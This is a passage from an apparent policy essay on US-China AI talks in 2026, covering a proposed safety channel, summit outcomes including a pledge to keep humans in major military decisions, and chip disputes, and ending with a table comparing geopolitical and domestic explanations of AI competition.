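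The channel's value depends on details that the governments have not published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that they have not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Cold War agreements were often more specific. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, and naval officers met regularly to review incidents. Having a channel also does not guarantee that the other side will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

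By the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent was describing a wider agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might restrict AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

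The clearest result was a military commitment. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had refused to accept Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which also covered smaller operations, but the president evidently did not think that every such limit would make the United States lose the race.

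Other disputes continued alongside the talks. The new chip rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. In early December, public reports were still unclear on whether officials had held the separate round of AI talks due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the September summit as producing no major breakthrough, and little since then contradicts that.

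The dialogue with Beijing may change rules inside the United States. Officials can warn Beijing about an accident only if a company has told them about it, and no federal law requires every frontier developer to report accidents. Supporters of mandatory reporting could cite an agreement with China, much as supporters of civil rights cited competition with the Soviet Union. But unless Congress also required the reports to be published, the Chinese government might learn of an American accident before the Americans it affected.

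### Geopolitical and domestic accounts compared

Most good explanations of the AI competition combine foreign and domestic causes, as Gourevitch intended his to do. Considering the two kinds of cause separately makes it easier to see what each fails to explain.

| | Geopolitical accounts | Domestic accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Main actors | States and their leaders | Officials, companies, courts, legislators and voters |
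| Cause | Fear of a rival's intentions, or the pursuit of power and growth | Groups that gain from a policy, and institutions that let them obtain it |
| Best evidence | Chip controls under two presidents; China's turn to its own chips | Different rules in different countries under the same rivalry; a chip rule without Congress, but no preemption law |
| Effect on privacy | Governments guard personal data from rivals and use more of it themselves | Depends on whether companies, agencies or privacy advocates have more influence |
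| Effect on information | More secrecy and fewer foreign products | Follows older habits, such as censorship in China and free-speech law in the United States |
| Effect on security | A lead may deter attack, or provoke the rival to respond in kind | Depends on who can inspect AI systems and the agencies that use them |
| Blind spot | Treats everyone in a country as having one interest | Can underestimate a real threat from abroad |
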